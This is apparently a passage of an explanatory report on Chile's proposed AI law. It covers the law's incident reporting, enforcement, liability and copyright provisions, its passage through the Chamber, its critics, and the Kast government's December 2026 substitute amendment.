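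The bill makes reporting serious incidents voluntary. It defines these as failures that cause or could cause a death, serious damage to health, major disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of fundamental rights, or harm to people, property or the environment. Anyone who identifies one "may" report it to the agency, which then tells the operator, but a company that discovers a dangerous fault in its own product has no duty to report it. The agency would therefore probably hear about incidents from victims and journalists, who usually find out later than the company. The operator should notify the people affected within 72 hours of learning of an incident, but article 24 sets no fine for failing to do so.

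### The council, the agency and the courts

The science minister, or someone the minister chooses, would chair the 15-member advisory council. Eight members would represent public bodies, including the ministries of defence and foreign affairs and the Data Protection Agency. The minister would appoint the other seven for two years: three academics, two people from the technology industry and two from civil society. Members would receive no pay. The council could give the minister useful knowledge, but because the minister would control who chairs it and choose all its outside experts, it could hardly stop a minister who wanted a different list.

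Enforcement falls to the Data Protection Agency. The Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia justified this choice in the preamble by arguing that every AI system runs on data. That is true, but data protection lawyers do not necessarily know how to judge whether a medical device or a power grid controller is safe. The government probably chose the agency mainly to avoid creating a second one.

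The agency can act on a complaint or on its own initiative, demand information and question staff. It must send the operator written charges, allow 15 working days for a defence, and finish within six months. The operator can challenge the decision in a court of appeals and finally in the Supreme Court. When it sets a fine, the agency considers how long the infringement lasted, how many people it affected, the operator's annual sales, and whether the operator repaired the damage and cooperated.

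To encourage innovation, any public body can set up a test space in its own field, where companies try out new systems for a limited time before release. The company and the body first agree on a plan. If the company follows the plan in good faith, it cannot receive an administrative fine, but it must compensate anyone it harms. It must also deal with significant risks immediately, or the public body can suspend the test. Small companies get priority access.

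People harmed by an AI system can sue its operator under article 28. A court can order the operator to stop the harmful act, pay compensation, prevent a repetition and publish the ruling in a newspaper at the operator's expense. These cases follow a faster civil procedure. In the preamble, the government describes this as liability for fault, which would normally require the victim to show that the operator was negligent. That is difficult when the evidence is inside a model that even its developers do not fully understand. The article does not mention fault, so a judge might have to decide whether victims must prove it.

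The last article changes copyright law. It lets anyone copy, adapt or distribute lawfully published works without payment or permission, if they do so only to extract, compare, classify or statistically analyse data from a large number of works. In the preamble, the government makes clear that this is meant to allow AI training. The exception covers companies as well as universities, and authors cannot opt out. The only limit is that the use must not be a disguised way of exploiting the works themselves. This would help developers of a model like Latam-GPT, who could train on Chilean books and newspapers without negotiating with each publisher, but it would also help their much richer competitors abroad.

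### Two employers

If a Chilean call centre used software that listens to its employees' voices and reports who sounds angry or discouraged, article 6(g) would ban that use, because the call centre is a deployer in Chile and the software infers emotions in a workplace. The ban does not depend on the ministry's list. The employees' consent would not lift the ban either, because the government allowed consent to therapeutic uses under (a) and (c) but wrote no exception into (g).

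Analysing emails instead of voices would probably not help the call centre. The bill defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, such as a face or a voice. But (g) does not use this term and covers any AI system that infers a person's emotions. The call centre risks a fine of up to 20,000 UTM, about 1.44 billion pesos or 1.5 million US dollars. Its employees could also sue for damages.

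Suppose a Chilean retailer rents a tool from a foreign company to rank job applicants by their CVs. The bill covers the foreign company because the retailer uses the rankings in Chile. Article 6 does not clearly ban the tool, since ranking people by their experience for a particular job is much narrower than general social scoring. The company's duties therefore depend on the ministry's lists. If the ministry lists hiring tools as high-risk, as the Europeans did, the seven duties apply and the maximum fine is 10,000 UTM, half the call centre's maximum. If it puts them on neither list, no fine applies, and rejected applicants would have to sue or use their rights under Law 21.719, once it takes effect.

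Even with hiring tools on the list, the agency might struggle to decide whom to fine. Article 8 lists requirements for high-risk systems but mostly does not assign them to particular operators. Only the foreign company can add logs or fix the training data, and the bill does not require it to appoint a representative in Chile. The retailer is much easier to reach, but it can do little about the tool except stop using it.

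## What happened to the AI bill, and what do its critics say?

The Chamber of Deputies passed a much shorter version of Boric's AI bill in October 2025, five months before he left office, and sent it to the Senate. On 4 December 2026 Kast's government filed an amendment that would replace the whole text, so senators now have two very different proposals to consider.

### Seventeen months in the Chamber

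Congress already had an AI bill when Boric's arrived. Eight deputies from parties including the Communists, the Christian Democrats and the populist Party of the People had filed it on 24 April 2023, according to Pulso Legislativo FADMED's *Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a legislative summary from the Universidad Católica's medical faculty. They wanted a national AI commission inside the science ministry to evaluate and authorise AI systems. Boric's ministers did not propose such a requirement. By August 2024 Congress had merged the two bills, and the government's text became the basis of the debate.

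Lawmakers consulted widely on regulating AI. The Chamber's science committee heard more than 35 guests in 2023 and 2024, according to *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025) by Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara, two law professors and a mathematician at the Universidad Católica. They add that the Senate had gathered more than 120 experts in 2023, who agreed that Chile should regulate the basic principles of AI. *Proyecto Ley IA* (2025), a slide deck arguing for the bill, also describes working groups with parliamentary advisers, the Senate's experts and industry.

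Boric gave the bill "simple urgency", which in theory gives a chamber 30 days to deal with it, but the deputies took 17 months. The Sociable reports a first approval on 4 August 2025, after which the bill went back to the committee. The Chamber passed it on 13 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Chamber of Deputies passed Bill regulating Artificial Intelligence systems, including design requirements*. During that time, the government amended its bill in five rounds. In the August 2025 round, it added AI literacy programmes, gave the state a role in building AI infrastructure and aligned the bill with its national plan for data centres.

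### What the deputies changed

The text lost almost half its articles.

| | Filed in May 2024 | Sent to the Senate in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Titles | 10 | 6 |
| Permanent articles | 32 | 18 |
| Transitional articles | 4 | 1 |
| Risk tiers | 4 | 4 |
| Highest fine | 20,000 UTM | 20,000 UTM |
| Advisory council | 15 members | None |
| AI-generated images, audio and text | No duty to label | Label or disclosure |

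The labelling duty closes a gap in the filed bill, but it would not have helped the girls in Almendralejo much, because a fake nude image humiliates its victim even if viewers know it is fake. A separate bill in Congress, on realistic AI imitations of a person's face, body or voice, is a better place to deal with that harm.

Dropping the council also has a drawback, because even a weak council would have made the science minister hear a second opinion on which systems are high-risk. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* (2026) reports the Senate's explanation that the bill sets stricter duties for AI in education, employment, health and public order. If the bill's articles name these fields, Congress has taken back some of the power that Boric's ministers wanted to exercise through a regulation.

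It is unclear who would enforce the law. Boric had chosen the Data Protection Agency. CADE Project's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* reports that the Chamber removed the plan for a dedicated enforcement authority and widened the mandate of the Council for Transparency, which oversees public access to government information. But CNN Chile says the bill creates an institution to supervise compliance, impose fines and audit high-risk systems. CADE Project's account is probably more accurate, since it deals specifically with what the Chamber changed. If so, companies would still face fines of 20,000 UTM, but the only body known to have gained powers mainly deals with the state.

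### Can a law sort AI by its use?

Amunátegui and colleagues think the bill is well intended but badly designed. They like its test spaces for new systems and its alignment with foreign rules. Their main objection is that nobody can classify a general-purpose model by its function, because the same model can write a poem, rank job applicants or advise a patient. They say the bill applies one set of rules to very different systems, so it regulates some too much and others too little.

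The professors trace the problem to Europe. The European Commission drafted its AI Act in 2021, before ChatGPT, and lawmakers later added a chapter on general-purpose models. Under that chapter, regulators presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took at least 10²⁵ calculations. The professors say no model had reached that level in 2024, but GPT-4 probably passed it in 2023. Training Latam-GPT, the region's own model, and the Llama model it is built on took about 6.4 × 10²⁴ calculations in total, by the formula Latam-GPT's developers use, which is below the threshold. The threshold is crude, but regulators can apply it to a model that has no fixed use. Boric's government copied the European tiers but left the threshold out.

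Aldo Valle, Etcheverry's successor as science minister, defended the bill when it went to the Senate. He said Chile was not deciding whether to use AI but "under which rules it will be used", and promised protected rights, innovation and public trust. His ministry also argued that AI was spreading through important sectors and that Chile needed to match international standards. These are good reasons to have a law, which the professors also want, but they do not address the professors' criticisms of this bill.

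A better answer from Valle would have been that the people who deploy a general model determine its use. A retailer that asks a chatbot to rank CVs is using it for hiring, and the law can hold the retailer to the rules for hiring tools. This works for duties that a deployer can carry out, such as having a trained person check the rankings, but not for those that only the developer can meet, such as managing the training data. The professors' objection is therefore right about roughly half of what the bill requires of high-risk systems.

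Amazon told the deputies that the definitions of unacceptable and high risk were too broad, as did Rodrigo Durán of CENIA, which coordinates Latam-GPT. Amazon has an interest in fewer duties, but parts of the filed text support the complaint. For example, the ban on systems that "affect" a person's honour might cover an ordinary image generator. Other witnesses said that the drafters had borrowed European terms with no equivalent in Chilean law, and the Council for Transparency warned that the bill could overlap with existing laws. According to The Sociable, Sebastian Martinez, who runs the software company Nisum in Chile, told Latin America Reports that some companies see regulation as an opportunity and others as a burden.

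Congress would struggle to satisfy both sets of critics. It could meet Amazon's objection by writing narrower, more detailed categories, but the professors expect new models to make any such list unworkable. They would replace the risk categories with rules for each sector and common technical standards for how developers build models.

Sectoral rules have a clear advantage in a small country. The banking regulator already knows how lenders assess borrowers, and the health authorities know how to judge a diagnostic device. The Data Protection Agency would have to learn both, and it does not yet have a board. Some experts the professors cite also want simpler rules, limited to fields the state has the capacity to supervise.

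The weakness is that some products fall between sectors. No regulator is clearly responsible for a chatbot that people use as a friend, for example. Common technical standards could cover it, but foreign companies build nearly all the large models that Chileans use, and they are unlikely to change how they train a model for a market of 20 million people. Chile would do better to adopt standards that bigger countries already enforce. The professors partly agree, since they want Chilean rules to be compatible with foreign ones.

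### The courts and the police

The Supreme Court (Corte Suprema) reviewed the filed bill in June 2024, because Congress must consult it on changes to the courts' powers. In *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024), the judges mostly approved. Chile has about 100 procedures for disputes with the state, and the judges would prefer special courts for these disputes, but they found that the bill's procedure largely fitted their own model. They wanted Congress to specify what kind of appeal could reach the Supreme Court, and they backed the faster procedure for people who sue over harm from AI.

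More important for victims, the Supreme Court noted that the claims in article 28 seem to presuppose the usual conditions for civil liability. Because the article does not mention fault, a victim's lawyer might have hoped to win without proving negligence. If judges later read the article as the Supreme Court did, victims will probably have to prove it.

The report also describes an exemption from the duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI. It covers systems that the law authorises for detecting, preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime, unless the public uses them to report offences. Police could therefore use a chatbot that poses as a person to talk to suspects online, if another law permits its use. This is much like undercover work, but a chatbot can talk to thousands of people at once.

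The judges did not assess the larger police exemption, which lets officers use live facial recognition in public places, because Congress had asked them only about the appeals procedure. CNN Chile describes the ban as having "very qualified" exceptions, but the filed text does not itself require a judge's order. Either the deputies narrowed the exemption or CNN Chile's description makes it sound narrower than it is. A sensible minimum would be a judge's order, a named suspect or missing person, and a time limit. Police would still need to be able to act first in an emergency and ask a judge afterwards.

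### The copyright exception

The last article of the filed bill would let developers train AI on published works without permission or payment. In 2026 Kast's government put nearly the same words into his "mega-reform", a separate economic package sent to Congress on 22 April that also cut corporate tax. The clause would have become article 71T of the intellectual property law.

Organisations of writers, journalists and artists objected to the clause. The science and finance ministries replied that copyright law needed to catch up with AI. The Chamber's finance committee rejected the clause, and on 20 May the full Chamber rejected it by 104 votes to 43, with 7 abstentions, according to *Provision in Kast’s sweeping reform bill*, an alert from EU SEE, a network that monitors conditions for civil society.

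The 104 votes were against only the copyright clause of the mega-reform, though EU SEE's text gives the impression that deputies rejected the whole package. Bloomberg's *Chile’s Kast Scores Win as Lower House Backs Economic Bill* (2026) reports that the Chamber approved the package that same day, voting on its roughly 40 proposals one by one and passing most of them. The vote on the copyright clause had no direct effect on the AI bill, which was already in the Senate.

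In July the finance minister, Jorge Quiroz, promised a "third version" of the article, while members of the Senate's finance committee doubted that it belonged in an economic package, according to El Mostrador's *La tercera vida de artículo sobre IA* (2026). Congress later gave the mega-reform its final approval, which the finance ministry celebrated in *Minister Quiroz on full Congressional approval and enactment of the Reconstruction Plan*. The copyright question was still open in December, so the package probably became law without settling it.

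A left-wing government and a right-wing one proposed a copyright exception in almost the same words, and two thirds of all deputies voted against it, so the dispute does not follow party lines. Both governments had a fair point that local developers such as CENIA are at a disadvantage, since a large American company can pay for licences or train its models in a country with looser rules. But the clause gave authors nothing in return, not even the right to refuse. European law allows commercial text and data mining unless the rights holder objects, and a Chilean version with that condition might have lost fewer votes. Congress could also limit the exception to research bodies and public-interest projects, which would cover Latam-GPT without exempting companies that can afford licences.

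### Kast's government wants a different law

Kast's science minister, Ximena Lincolao, announced in August 2026 that she would replace the bill's whole text. She called Boric's version "incongruent" and criticised it for following Europe's focus on preventing risks and banning uses. T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reports that she looked instead to the United States and Singapore, which she saw as better at attracting investment and innovation.

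Her description of the bill is a little unfair. It has seven bans, but most software would fall into the lowest tier, where the bill imposes no fines on companies. The United States also has rules. Amunátegui and colleagues list California's 2025 law on large AI developers, which they say covers more than half of the world's most important AI companies. Singapore relies mostly on voluntary guidance and testing, which suits a state with expert regulators and close ties to the companies it oversees. Chile would have to build that expertise before copying this approach.

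Experts soon warned that the government would have to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected (Corvalán, 2026, *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley*). Lincolao answered a month later that the choice between innovation and safety was a false dilemma. In an interview with Gómez (2026), *Ximena Lincolao*, she accepted that AI will increase unemployment and said she was counting on training to deal with it. She wanted to change the tone of the debate because "fear paralyses". According to Cooperativa's *Lincolao llama a dejar el miedo en debate de la IA* (2026), she said that a country that only observes is a passenger, and she planned a flexible law with no risk categories that would allow experiments "at all levels".

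She is right that safety and innovation can go together. Hospitals buy more diagnostic software when they trust it, and clear rules help build that trust. But she wants to replace a bill that Valle defended with the same argument. The disagreement is about who bears the risk while nobody yet knows whether a system works. Boric's bill would make companies that build or use high-risk systems assess them and keep records. A law without risk categories leaves more of that risk with the people the system affects, who can complain or sue after something goes wrong.

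The ministry had promised her amendment for the end of September, but it was late, and a Senate committee lost patience waiting for it. Gandolfi (2026) reports in *Ley de IA en Chile* that on 26 October the committee unanimously approved the general idea of the bill it already had. Its five members, led by Rojo Edwards, come from both the left and the right. Their vote shows they want some law on AI, but doesn't commit any of them to Boric's articles. They proposed 4 December as the deadline for amendments, and the bill still needed a full Senate vote.

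Part of the delay came from inside the government. Cooperativa's *“Pasada de máquina” de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026) reported on 4 November that Lincolao's draft had met technical, legal and fiscal objections from the finance ministry, the president's own advisers and the ministry that handles relations with Congress. The most expensive idea was to let technology firms deduct the full price of their equipment from their taxable profits immediately. At a tax rate of 25%, a company that bought $100 million of servers could cut its tax bill by $25 million at once instead of over several years. The state would recover much of this later, when the company had nothing left to deduct, but until then it would have to spend less or borrow.

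Lincolao filed the amendment on the last day. In *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA* (Olmos and Rivera, 2026), she says it "enshrines the freedom to innovate". It is a framework law that lets people develop and use AI without prior authorisation, puts much of its emphasis on the state, and leaves penalties to sectoral and general laws. It does not settle the tax incentives or the use of copyrighted works, which Congress still has to debate.

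The change to penalties matters much more than the promise of no prior authorisation, because Boric's filed bill already let a company release a high-risk system without a permit. Only the deputies' bill of 2023 proposed permits. Under Boric's bill, a call centre that used software to read its employees' emotions would risk a fine of up to 20,000 UTM. Under Lincolao's amendment, the employees would have to rely on existing labour and data protection law, and Congress has postponed the new data protection law to late 2027. The amendment resembles the Universidad Católica professors' proposal for sectoral rules, but their proposal works only if those rules exist. If Congress passes the framework first and the sectoral laws take years, many harmful uses will carry no specific penalty in the meantime.

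If the Senate adopts Lincolao's text, the bill goes back to the Chamber, where deputies have already voted for the risk tiers and against free use of copyrighted works. That may be why she left copyright out.
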